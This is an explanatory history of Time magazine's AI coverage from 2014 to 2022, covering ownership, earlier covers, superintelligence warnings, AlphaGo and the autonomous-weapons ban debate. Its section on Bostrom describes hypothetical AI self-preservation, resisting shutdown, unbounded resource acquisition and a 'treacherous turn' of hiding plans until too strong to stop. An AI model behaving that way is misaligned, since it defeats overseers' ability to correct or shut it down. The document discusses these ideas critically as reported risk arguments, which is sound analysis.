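# Time magazine on AI and AI risk before ChatGPT, 2014 to 2022

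## How Time covered technology, and what it had said about AI before 2014

Time is an American general news magazine. Briton Hadden and Henry Luce founded it in New York in 1923 to tell the news through people. It came out weekly until March 2020 and every other week after that. For most of its history, Time covered artificial intelligence (AI) only occasionally. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the subject new prominence in 2014 by publicly warning of its dangers. By the time OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Time had published several different kinds of AI story.

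The warnings of 2014 concerned superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, and existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Time then covered autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision and which headline writers often call "killer robots". Later it also wrote about facial analysis, which is software that guesses traits such as gender from a face (facial recognition identifies the person). It covered large language models too, which are neural networks that can write and converse because they are trained on vast amounts of text to predict words. The advances behind much of this came from deep learning, in which engineers train many-layered neural networks on data instead of programming rules by hand.

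Most of Time's readers did not read it in print. In a September 2018 note to staff, the editor, Edward Felsenthal, put the total audience at 100 million people and the magazine's subscribers at 2 million. The website, time.com, published far more than the print issue could fit, so an article "in Time" may never have appeared in the magazine. The cover still mattered. In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, *Time EIC Edward Felsenthal thinks everything is awesome* (2018), Felsenthal called it "phenomenal real-estate in journalism" and described building video and web projects around it.

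### Five kinds of article

Framing is choosing what a story is about, who speaks in it and what counts as the problem. Time's format determined much of its framing.

The quickest format to produce was the short news item about someone else's statement. A famous person gives an interview or signs an open letter, and a staff writer summarizes it in a few paragraphs for the website. The reader learns what the person said, and perhaps why, but not whether specialists agree. A list of famous opinions collects several such statements. It can show that prominent people disagree, but each person gets about the same few lines, and they are chosen more for fame than for knowledge of the field.

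A guest essay is an opinion piece by an outside author, which Time says need not reflect its editors' views. The website files these essays under "Ideas". The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote one in response to the warnings of 2014. In a guest essay, someone who knows an argument well can present it in full, but that person often has a stake in the matter, and no opponent replies on the same page.

Time also publishes the Time 100, an annual list of the people it considers most influential. For each entry it asks an outside admirer, sometimes a friend or colleague, to write a short tribute. Because these writers are there to praise, a tribute is decent evidence of a person's standing but poor evidence of anything else.

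For a reported feature, a journalist interviews people on more than one side, reads documents and sees things first-hand. This format is the most likely to uncover unpublished facts, as Billy Perrigo's reporting did towards the end of the period. It also gives readers the best chance to compare a company's claims about its product with what other people have seen of it.

### Writers and owners

Before 2023 Time had no staff dedicated to AI. General reporters, technology writers and outside contributors covered it when events called for it. That changed quickly after ChatGPT. In February 2023 the magazine ran a cover story on the race between companies to release AI products. In *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, its two correspondents, Chow and Perrigo, told newsletter readers struggling to keep up with AI news that "we cover it for a living". Felsenthal had asked them for the piece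 only the week before. By June, Time's *Artificial Intelligence* page carried stories by Perrigo, Will Henshall and Astha Rajvanshi, along with Felsenthal's interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Time published the first TIME100 AI, a list of a hundred influential people in the field, on 7 September 2023. Its new editor introduced the list in Jacobs (2023), *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. In the print version of his note, Jacobs (2023), *From the Editor*, he wrote that generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) had first appeared on Time's cover that February, and that Time made the list because "people and influence" were what it reported best. Time had kept its founders' focus on people for a century, and that focus shaped the list, which included 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders by the magazine's own count (Time, 2023).

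Time seems never to have announced an AI desk. When its chief executive, Sibley, told staff in 2023 that Felsenthal was stepping down as editor, she praised him for taking the magazine into new subject areas, "including business, health and climate" (*TIME Announces Editorial Leadership Transition*). Her examples did not include AI, although it had already been on the cover. February 2023 is therefore the best date for the start of dedicated coverage, and the September list was its first large product.

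Time changed hands twice in 2018. Its founders' company, Time Inc., had published it from the beginning, and was part of the conglomerate Time Warner from 1990 to 2014. Meredith Corporation, an Iowa publisher mainly of lifestyle magazines, completed its purchase of Time Inc. in January 2018 and was looking for a buyer for Time by March. In September it agreed to sell the magazine to Marc Benioff and his wife Lynne for $190 million in cash, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in *Benioffs to Buy Time Magazine for $190 Million*. Marc Benioff co-founded and runs Salesforce, which sells business software, including AI products.

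Meredith, the seller, announced that the Benioffs would stay out of daily operations and journalistic decisions, KQED reported. Felsenthal, the editor, told staff that the couple would hold Time as a family investment with no connection to Salesforce, and passed on Benioff's promise to "take on no operational responsibility". When CJR pressed him on the owners' role, he answered that "obviously we're going to be in close touch" and that the team would carry on as it had under Meredith and Time Inc.

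There is little evidence to test those assurances against, and it concerns climate more than AI. After Time named the climate activist Greta Thunberg its Person of the Year for 2019, some people wondered about the influence of its owner, Benioff, who also campaigned on climate. He replied in a CNN interview, reported in KVIA's *Marc Benioff bought Time Magazine to help address a 'crisis of trust'*, that he had decided when he bought the magazine to stay out of editorial decisions. He did write for Time, whose author page, *Marc Benioff*, lists pieces from 2019 to 2021 on journalism, planting trees and Colin Powell, none with AI in the headline. His 2019 essay, *We Need Journalism to Elevate Humanity*, has one sentence on AI, which balances the prospect of people becoming "smarter, wealthier and healthier" against the power of algorithms to choose what they read.

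That page is incomplete, however. It omits an essay by Marc Benioff, Time's owner, about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which the magazine published about two years after ChatGPT's release. The technology site Gizmodo immediately objected, in *Billionaire Marc Benioff, Owner of Time, Uses Magazine to Promote His AI Software*, that he sold the kind of software he was praising. Time had at least disclosed the conflict in a note under his byline, which gives both his job at Salesforce and his ownership of the magazine. No comparable case from 2018 to 2022 has come to light. This is only limited evidence that he didn't influence coverage in those years, because an owner can affect which stories editors decide not to pursue without leaving a trace.

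The clearest commercial tie between a technology company and a Time cover in these years involved Intel, not Benioff. Time's sales staff sold the chipmaker an issue about drones and their uses in war, farming and rescue, and Intel flew a formation of lit drones to make the cover picture, including the red border. Felsenthal cited the issue to CJR as an example of good business.

### The covers of 1950, 1996 and 2011

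Time's cover of 23 January 1950 showed Harvard's new Mark III computer as a naval officer, with the caption "Can man build a superman?" The artist was Boris Artzybasheff, whose style History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III* calls "bizarrely anthropomorphic". The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Time Magazine cover with Harvard Mark III*, describes the figure as having one eye, a cap, and two arms, with paper tape in one hand and the other at a teletype key.

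The unsigned story inside, Time's *The Thinking Machine*, opens with an older Harvard computer called Bessie, a "priestess of science" with 760,000 parts. It explains that an adding machine stops after each command, whereas Bessie takes in a set of instructions on punched tape and works through them on its own, holding intermediate figures in memory until it needs them. The story also explains binary arithmetic (2 is 10, 5 is 101), which the machines used because a relay or vacuum tube has two states, signal and no signal. The Mark III, built for the Navy, was 250 times as fast as Bessie.

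Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the science of communication and control, raised the alarm. He foresaw factories without workers and a second industrial revolution that would devalue the human brain as the first had devalued the arm. Time immediately added that many of his colleagues accused him of sensationalism. It contrasted him with Howard Aiken, the head of the Harvard laboratory, who granted that the machines showed, in rudimentary form, every attribute of human thinking except imagination, which he could not define. On the last page, Time's writer wondered whether the machines would one day rule, "perhaps without seeming to rule", and let Aiken's young engineers reply. They joked that we blame a machine as if it were a responsible person when it behaves badly, but call it a tool made by clever humans when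 it does well.

Much of the later coverage follows the same plan, with a machine given a face, an eminent man making predictions, a practical man who doubts him, and a light ending that leaves the question open. According to Time's *The Computer in Society* (2013), the next cover story about computers did not appear until April 1965, when more than 22,000 were in use. It covered their spread through business and medicine.

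Time's cover story of 25 March 1996, *Can Machines Think?* (Wright, 1996), was prompted by a match in which the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat the IBM computer Deep Blue after losing the first game. Wright used the match to explain why chess is a bad measure of intelligence. Chess has fixed rules and finite options, and Deep Blue won its game by brute calculation, but no computer could yet manage small talk, jokes or common sense. Wright also corrected a misunderstanding of the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, meant it to replace the question of whether machines think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

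The story then turns to philosophy and to sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences. Wright gave most of his space to a dispute between David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett over Cog, a robot then under construction at MIT. Cog was to have a skin that would send a signal to its processor on contact, and the processor would pull the hand away from anything harmful. Chalmers argued that this describes the whole reflex without mentioning pain, so it is a mystery why people, who have the same reflex, also feel something. Dennett answered that the mind is the brain, so consciousness does whatever the brain does. The account is fair, and unusually demanding for a general magazine. It raises concerns about human dignity and briefly mentions jobs, but nobody in it fears that machines might escape human control.

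That fear does appear, briefly, in the cover story of 21 February 2011. Lev Grossman, better known as Time's book critic, wrote about the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. Time (2011) focused on Ray Kurzweil, who had plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy in each year back to 1900 and found that it kept doubling. Extending the curve, Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by the mid-2020s, computers to match human intelligence by the end of that decade, and the singularity to arrive in 2045. Grossman also cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work would design a better machine, which would design a better one still.

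Grossman told readers to take this as "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". The critics he quoted or summarised mostly doubted that it could happen. The biologist Dennis Bray, for example, argued that living cells store far more information than circuits do. The article spent about a paragraph on what might go wrong if it did happen. There, Kurzweil conceded that some risk could not be removed, because nobody can know what a highly advanced AI would choose to do, and Grossman mentioned that the Singularity Institute, a San Francisco organisation, was working to make AI "friendly". Life extension got far more room and supplied the headline, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Time accurately described the AI of 2011 as systems that each mastered one narrow task and could not hold a conversation at a party, a description that ChatGPT had made out of date within twelve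 years.

Believers in the Singularity were pleased with the coverage, which the Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* called "prominent and generally favorable". Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* was more detached, and took the subject's place on the cover of "stodgy old Time" as a sign that the idea was now mainstream, or possibly past its peak.

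### How other coverage compared

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) suggests that hopeful coverage with a little dread was normal for the American press. The study covered The New York Times, not Time. Fast and Horvitz took some 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than 3 million articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for optimism or pessimism and marked any hopes or concerns it contained from a set list.

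Articles mentioning AI rose steeply from late 2009, and over the thirty years optimistic ones outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles raising concern about losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, but the concern was still uncommon, with 231 mentions in the whole collection. The tagging was somewhat loose, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if a single worker saw it. When they checked that rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the tags were wrong.

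Fast and Horvitz could not say what caused the rise after 2009. They pointed to the revival of neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar, California, on the long-term future of the field. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-written the meeting's report. Fear for jobs grew sharply in the later years, as did hopes for AI in medicine. Ethical concerns grew too, and Fast and Horvitz attributed this partly to worries about humanity's survival. As an example, they cited a 2015 New York Times article about what troubled Musk and Hawking.

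## Warnings about superintelligence and the victory of AlphaGo, 2014 to 2018

Time's coverage of the 2014 warnings began on 27 October with an item of four short paragraphs. In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, Kedmey (2014) reported that Musk, speaking at an MIT symposium the previous Friday, had called AI the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. Musk compared the people developing it to the man in horror stories who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Kedmey took the remarks from a Washington Post report and quoted nobody else.

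The item made Musk sound firmer than he had been. He was answering an audience question at an aerospace event, and Silicon Republic quoted more of his answer. Musk said that if he had to guess, AI was "probably" the biggest threat, and that he was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulatory oversight. Kedmey reported this as a call for an international regulatory framework. Kedmey also left out a likely source of Musk's worry. *Will the machines take over*, in The Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that Musk had apparently been reading *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

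In December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Time followed up with a list of five "very smart people" who feared the same thing: Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, the documentary maker James Barrat and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

Hawking argued that a machine could redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. Time also quoted a column from May in which he compared humanity's lack of preparation to answering a message from an approaching alien civilisation with "OK, call us when you get here". Time credited the column to Hawking alone, although he had written it with three other scientists. One was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, so readers did not learn that a leading AI researcher shared the concern.

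Vinge had argued in a 1993 essay that automation gives such an advantage that a country that bans it only ensures someone else gets it first. If he was right, the regulation Musk wanted would not work. Time printed the two opinions a few paragraphs apart without noting the conflict.

### Bostrom's argument, and Time's version of it

Bostrom's case starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and such skill can serve any purpose. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the paper behind the relevant chapter of the book, gives the example of a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom claimed only that such a machine is possible, though he thought it would probably be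 easier to build than one with human values. If he is right, a very intelligent machine will not necessarily be kind.

He then argued that machines with very different goals would behave in similar ways to achieve them. Whatever its goal, a machine is more likely to succeed if it still exists, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent and controls more resources. The pi calculator would therefore have a reason to avoid being shut down, even if it placed no value on its own survival, and a reason to turn as much matter and energy as it could into computers. Even a modest goal would not prevent this behaviour. Bostrom imagined a machine with the task of making 32 paperclips. If it had no reason to limit its effort, it could go on acquiring resources for ever to keep checking that it had really made 32. Such a machine would not need to hate people to treat them as a possible threat to its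 plans and as raw material.

Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve further. Growth could therefore speed up sharply once the system does much of the work itself, as Brundage (2015) explained in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book. If one project got far enough ahead, its system could impose its goal on the whole world before anyone else caught up. Testing the system beforehand might not help. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine hides a plan that its makers would reject until it is too strong for them to stop. Its good behaviour while weak would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

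Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than a prediction. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Betz (2017) reconstructed the argument premise by premise and summarized it as saying that a rapid explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one.

Critics have mostly attacked the part about speed, and Brundage cited three of them. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that growing complexity might limit machines as it limits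 human minds. If these critics are right, people would have more time to notice and correct a machine's bad goal, but a machine could still have one. Brundage agreed that Bostrom had not settled the question of speed, but thought the danger plausible enough to justify starting research immediately.

Little of this appeared in Time. The entry on Bostrom focused on how machines might kill people. They could "decide to eradicate humans extremely quickly", using undetected pathogens, human recruits or brute force, and would leave behind "a Disneyland without children". In its introduction, Time suggested that an AI might exterminate any creatures it saw as competitors for control of the Earth. This motive, rivalry with humans, differs from the one in Bostrom's example of the pi calculator.

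The list included the argument about resources but attributed it to Barrat. He warned that even a machine built to play chess could end up competing with humans, whom Time called "the greatest resource hogs Earth has ever known". Time's summary described intelligent beings as "innately driven" to gather resources, wording that Bostrom had specifically criticised. He wrote that people have no drive to file tax returns, but file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. The distinction matters because an engineer could hope to leave a particular drive out of a machine, but would find it much harder to build one that has a goal and no reason to seek the means of achieving it.

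### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Hawking and Musk in a guest essay, "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence". It went online on 19 December 2014, according to Time's *Ray Kurzweil* page, with a subheading about how to make AI safe. It also appeared in print. Thought Leader, a South African opinion site, cited it from page 20 of the 29 December issue.

Kurzweil argued mainly that AI is widely shared. He wrote that a billion or more people already had it on their phones and that it would make all of them more capable. He contrasted this with films in which a few people fight over one powerful machine, or the machine fights everyone. As a precedent, he cited the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where biologists met to agree on safety guidelines for genetic engineering. There had been no serious accident in the four decades since. He also pointed to cures for disease and a cleaner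 environment, and concluded that people had "a moral imperative to realize this promise while controlling the peril".

Kurzweil's point about sharing is a real challenge to Bostrom, whose worst case needs one project to get far ahead of the others. It resembles Hanson's objection. But people can use a product without controlling it, as phone owners did in 2014 when they relied on AI that a handful of companies had built and ran. Kurzweil's belief in accelerating progress also counts against him, because when progress accelerates, a lead of a few months can become a very large lead in ability.

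Kurzweil's comparison with biology is weaker, because a microbe does not behave well under inspection in order to escape later, as Bostrom feared a machine might. Forty years without an accident are therefore more reassuring about genetic engineering than they would be about a superintelligence. Kurzweil was replying to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and he said little about what goals a superintelligence would have.

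### The events of early 2015

In January 2015 the warnings began to attract research money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for such work. According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, most of the money was for technical AI research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. Fortune (2015) reported that the institute had awarded $7 million in grants by July. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of this was for a centre led by Bostrom.

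Later that January, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates took questions on Reddit, and a user asked him how much of a threat superintelligence would be. Quartz quoted his answer in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought should be good if people managed it well. A few decades after that, he expected them to be intelligent enough to worry about.

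Searches found no Time item from 2015 on the letter, the gift or Gates's answer. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, Galef (2015) listed a sample of the press coverage for the institute. The sample included Wired, Mashable and The Christian Science Monitor but not Time, which is weak evidence that Time did not cover the story. If it didn't, Time's readers got the warnings in 2014 but missed the news that scientists were starting to work on the problem.

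### The lists of 2014 and 2016

Gates's concern did appear in a second list, which Matt Peckham wrote for Time, apparently in May 2016. Peckham gathered seven opinions from "today's brightest programmers, philosophers and entrepreneurs". Three of the seven people had been on the 2014 list.

| Person | Work | 2014 list | 2016 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking | Physicist | AI could end the human race | AI could end war and disease, or be the last event in history |
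| Elon Musk | Entrepreneur | AI is the biggest existential threat | Same warning, with a mild call for oversight |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | Machines could quickly wipe people out | Same warning |
| James Barrat | Writer and documentary maker | AI would compete with people for resources | – |
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | Nobody can prevent the singularity, and extinction is possible | – |
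| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft | – | Good for work at first, a concern in a few decades |
| Sam Altman | Head of the start-up investor Y Combinator | – | Superhuman AI in a matter of decades, safer if open to all |
| Michio Kaku | Physicist and author | – | A problem for the end of the century |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor, Google engineering director | – | Human-level AI by 2029, with great benefits |

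All five people on the 2014 list gave warnings. Peckham's 2016 list was more balanced and quoted Musk more accurately, restoring the words "increasingly inclined", which Kedmey had left out. Hawking's entry now included the hopeful part of his view, which Peckham took from the same May 2014 column. Unlike the 2014 list, Peckham's mentioned that other scientists had also signed the column.

None of the five people on the first list did machine-learning research. Kurzweil, on the second, came closest and, counted generously, was the only one of the nine who did. He had worked on AI for decades, and by 2017 he was running a group at Google whose software drafted automatic replies to emails (Thompson 2017, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*). Altman had recently helped to found OpenAI, but he was an investor and manager. Peckham described OpenAI as a "system" that anyone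 would be able to use, and this openness was supposed to offset the risks. OpenAI later stopped making its leading models open.

Time's choice of people affected its message, because many researchers disagreed with the famous names. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that disagreement in its headline within days of Gates's remark. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another researcher said he worried about the danger no more than about overpopulation on Mars. Time could have asked experts on either side, since Russell shared Hawking's fears, but it asked none.

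Four of the seven people on Peckham's list gave some idea of timing. Altman and Gates spoke vaguely of decades, while Kurzweil named 2029 and Kaku put the problem at the end of the century. By December 2026, Kurzweil's date looked realistic and Kaku's looked many decades too late. Kaku added that if all else failed, people could put a chip in robots' brains "to shut them off". Peckham quoted Bostrom's 2014 book in the same list but left out its explanation of why a capable machine would have a reason to stop people from shutting it off.

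### AlphaGo

Peckham opened his list with computers that beat chess grandmasters. He did not mention Go, in which a much more recent program, AlphaGo, had just beaten one of the best players alive. In Go, an ancient Chinese game, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Time had covered AlphaGo on 27 January 2016 in *Google's AI Just Did Something Nobody Thought Possible* (Fitzpatrick, 2016). DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owned, built the program, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described it in the journal Nature.

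A computer cannot play Go by searching every possible sequence of moves. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which allows roughly 250^150, or 10^360, sequences. Chess is also too large to search completely, but a chess program can look some way ahead and score the resulting position with a formula that its programmers wrote. Nobody had managed to write a good enough formula for Go, so DeepMind used deep learning to train networks that could judge positions and suggest moves.

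The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, after which it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. The best result from other research groups was 44%. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins.

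The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because positions from the same game are so alike. They therefore produced 30 million new positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself.

A tree search combines the two networks. AlphaGo explores many continuations from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. Here *Q* is the average result of earlier explorations of that move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus directs the search towards promising moves, but shrinks as a move is tried more often, so that the search also explores others. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo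 averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played from there to the end, and updates *Q* for every move along the path. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often. Searching this way, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against a professional than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Fitzpatrick described AlphaGo as two programs, one that considers the board and one that picks the next move. This fairly summarizes the networks but leaves out the search, without which they played only about as well as the best earlier programs. He also wrote that chess programs map out "every possible move", which they cannot do.

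Fitzpatrick correctly reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs (494 out of 495). Other details are wrong or exaggerated. He wrote that AlphaGo had beaten "one of the world's best human players" five games to nil. The player, whom he did not name, was Fan Hui, the European champion from 2013 to 2015. Fan held the professional rank of 2 dan on a scale that goes up to 9, and the strongest players were in East Asia. According to the headline, nobody had thought the feat possible, but Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed it was at least a decade away.

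Fitzpatrick also gave the number of possible boards as 10^761 (now shown as "10761" on Time's website, which has lost the superscript). This is too high, because the board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. The larger figure may be an estimate of the number of possible games, which is far greater because players can reach the same board by making moves in many orders.

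At the end of the article, Fitzpatrick looked forward to uses of the technique in medicine and business. He did not mention risk, although Time had published its list of five people who feared AI thirteen months earlier. AlphaGo's victory showed that experts could be wrong by a decade about when a machine would master something, and Time might have asked what that meant for the longer-term forecasts it had been printing. The victory was not a sign that superintelligence was near, since AlphaGo could only play Go.

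In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean world champion and one of the best Go players in the world. It won four games to one. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), Lee won the fourth game and came close in the fifth, where AlphaGo recovered from what looked like an early mistake and Lee resigned after 280 moves. Fortune (2016), then Time's sister magazine, reported the final game, but searches found no Time item on the match.

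Time honoured Hassabis in the Time 100 of 2017 and asked Kurzweil to write the tribute. Kurzweil had already been the subject of Time's 2011 cover story on the singularity, and had written its reply to Hawking and Musk and its tribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In *Demis Hassabis*, he praised AlphaGo's victory over Lee as a milestone that had come at least ten years early. He also wrote that Hassabis was "deeply committed to keeping AI safe" and had been a leader in establishing ethical guidelines, but he did not describe the guidelines or name anything DeepMind had done to follow them. Time disclosed under the tribute that Kurzweil was a director of engineering at Google, DeepMind's owner.

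## Autonomous weapons and the campaign to ban them, 2015 to 2021

In July 2015 Demis Hassabis joined more than a thousand other AI and robotics researchers in calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Nolan Feeney covered their open letter for Time on 27 July. *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015) gives the article's headline as "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak Call for Ban on AI Weapons". Wozniak co-founded Apple, and none of the three was an AI researcher.

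The item's opening sentence also put Hawking and Musk first. Siegel (2015) reposted that sentence for roboticists in *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking join call for ban on artificially intelligent weapons*. Feeney wrote that the two had joined "scores" of experts, which was a large undercount. According to GBH (2015), the letter was the idea of Stuart Russell, the AI researcher whose name Time had left off Hawking's column the year before. Russell and a colleague, Toby Walsh, announced the letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, pointed out that the signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations.

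Most of the press made the same choice as Time. Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, listed 1,821 articles in about forty languages and found that much of the attention went to the famous names. The total is slightly inflated because it includes articles about a question-and-answer session Hawking was holding on Reddit. Computerworld, however, began its headline with "Leading A.I. researchers".

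The signatories of the letter, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) helped to organise, asked for a fairly narrow ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" left room for missile defences. They defined autonomous weapons in the usual way and gave the example of an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet preset criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

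The signatories' main argument was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need expensive materials that are hard to get. They expected that if one major power developed such weapons, the others would follow and mass-produce them, until they reached the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. They thought the weapons were feasible within years. They also admitted to a professional interest, because a public backlash against AI weapons could keep the field from delivering its other benefits.

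None of this requires superintelligence. A quadcopter that follows its orders perfectly is dangerous because of the person giving them, whereas Musk and Hawking had warned in 2014 about machines that nobody could control. Nine months later, Time's headline about the letter named both men, so a reader could easily have taken the letter for a repeat of that warning.

Low cost also makes a ban harder to enforce. In The Conversation, Walsh conceded that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. He cited as a precedent the United Nations protocol on blinding lasers, in force since 1998. Doctors still use lasers to correct eyesight, but no arms manufacturer sells lasers for blinding people. Walsh expected a ban on autonomous weapons to create a similar stigma among armies. Terrorists would ignore the ban, but they would have to build the weapons themselves because they could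 not buy them. That obstacle shrinks as the weapons become easier to build.

### Perrigo's feature on the Geneva talks

Time covered the subject much more fully in *A Global Arms Race for Killer Robots Is Transforming the Battlefield*, a feature by Billy Perrigo published on 9 April 2018. That day, a week of talks opened in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Eighty-four countries took part, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). This was the fifth such meeting since 2014, according to *Five years of campaigning, CCW continues* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Perrigo dated the first talks a year too early. The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had launched in April 2013 to demand a ban before anyone used the weapons.

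Perrigo collected evidence that autonomous weapons were close. In a Pentagon video from January 2017, 103 drones flew over California in a swarm while an algorithm chose their paths. The drones were unarmed and picked no targets, so they demonstrated only autonomous flight. In July 2017, the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had announced that it was developing a weapon whose neural network would decide whether to shoot. The campaign wanted to ban this function, but the announcement was not evidence of a working weapon. Perrigo also reported that China had tested autonomous technologies on land, at sea and in the air, and that South Korea was planning a drone swarm for use in a war with the North.

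His best evidence was the Harop, an Israeli drone that can dive onto a source of radar signals without human direction. In April 2016 a Harop reportedly struck in Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan disputed, and seven people died. Because the Harop can also operate under human direction, Perrigo wrote that it was unclear whether the seven were the first people killed by a killer robot, though earlier in the article he had called the weapon "fully autonomous" without qualification.

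One possible case in two years is little support for a headline about transforming the battlefield. The photographs, US Navy handouts from 2013, don't support it either. They show the X-47B, an experimental unmanned jet that Perrigo never mentions.

By then 22 countries backed a ban, and Gizmodo put the number at 26 later in 2018. But Perrigo noted that none of the 22 was developing the technology and that most had small militaries.

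Perrigo's best-known source was Noel Sharkey, a professor who was head judge on the BBC's *Robot Wars* and a leading member of the campaign. Perrigo also spoke to Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator; Elke Schwarz, who studies the ethics of violent technologies; and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Perrigo disclosed that Scharre had helped to establish the Pentagon's policy on autonomy. A Pentagon spokesperson supplied a statement. Perrigo did not quote Musk or Hawking. His sources were far better informed than the people on Time's 2014 list, but they leaned towards the campaign and included nobody who builds or commands such weapons.

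### Would a ban work?

When Perrigo's feature was published, governments still had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. Scharre told Perrigo that some people imagined the Terminator and others "a roomba with a gun". Sharkey proposed banning the automation of only two functions, selecting a target and applying violent force to it. He insisted that this would not affect civilian AI or systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human could.

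The second assurance is doubtful. A missile defence system that works without a human also selects a target and applies force to it, so Sharkey's two functions cover it unless the treaty adds a further condition, such as a rule about attacking people or the word "offensive" from the 2015 letter. Perrigo did not raise this with Sharkey. It matters because Scharre's first objection was that bans succeed only when everyone can see clearly what they forbid. The line is even harder to draw for a drone like the Harop, which works with or without a human, because an inspector would have to know how its owner had used it on the day.

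The US government agreed with the campaign that humans should exercise judgement, but not that a treaty should require it. Pentagon policy was that weapons should allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The campaign wanted meaningful human control written into international law. A government can revise its own policy and decide for itself what counts as appropriate. The spokesperson told Time that the United States supported the discussions but wanted them grounded "in reality rather than speculative scenarios". Russia also considered existing law sufficient, and China had said little.

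Scharre's second objection was that states break treaties when a weapon would help them win a major war. In his view, they hold back from using such a weapon because they fear the enemy will use it against them. Sharkey thought a treaty would restrain states by making the weapons shameful.

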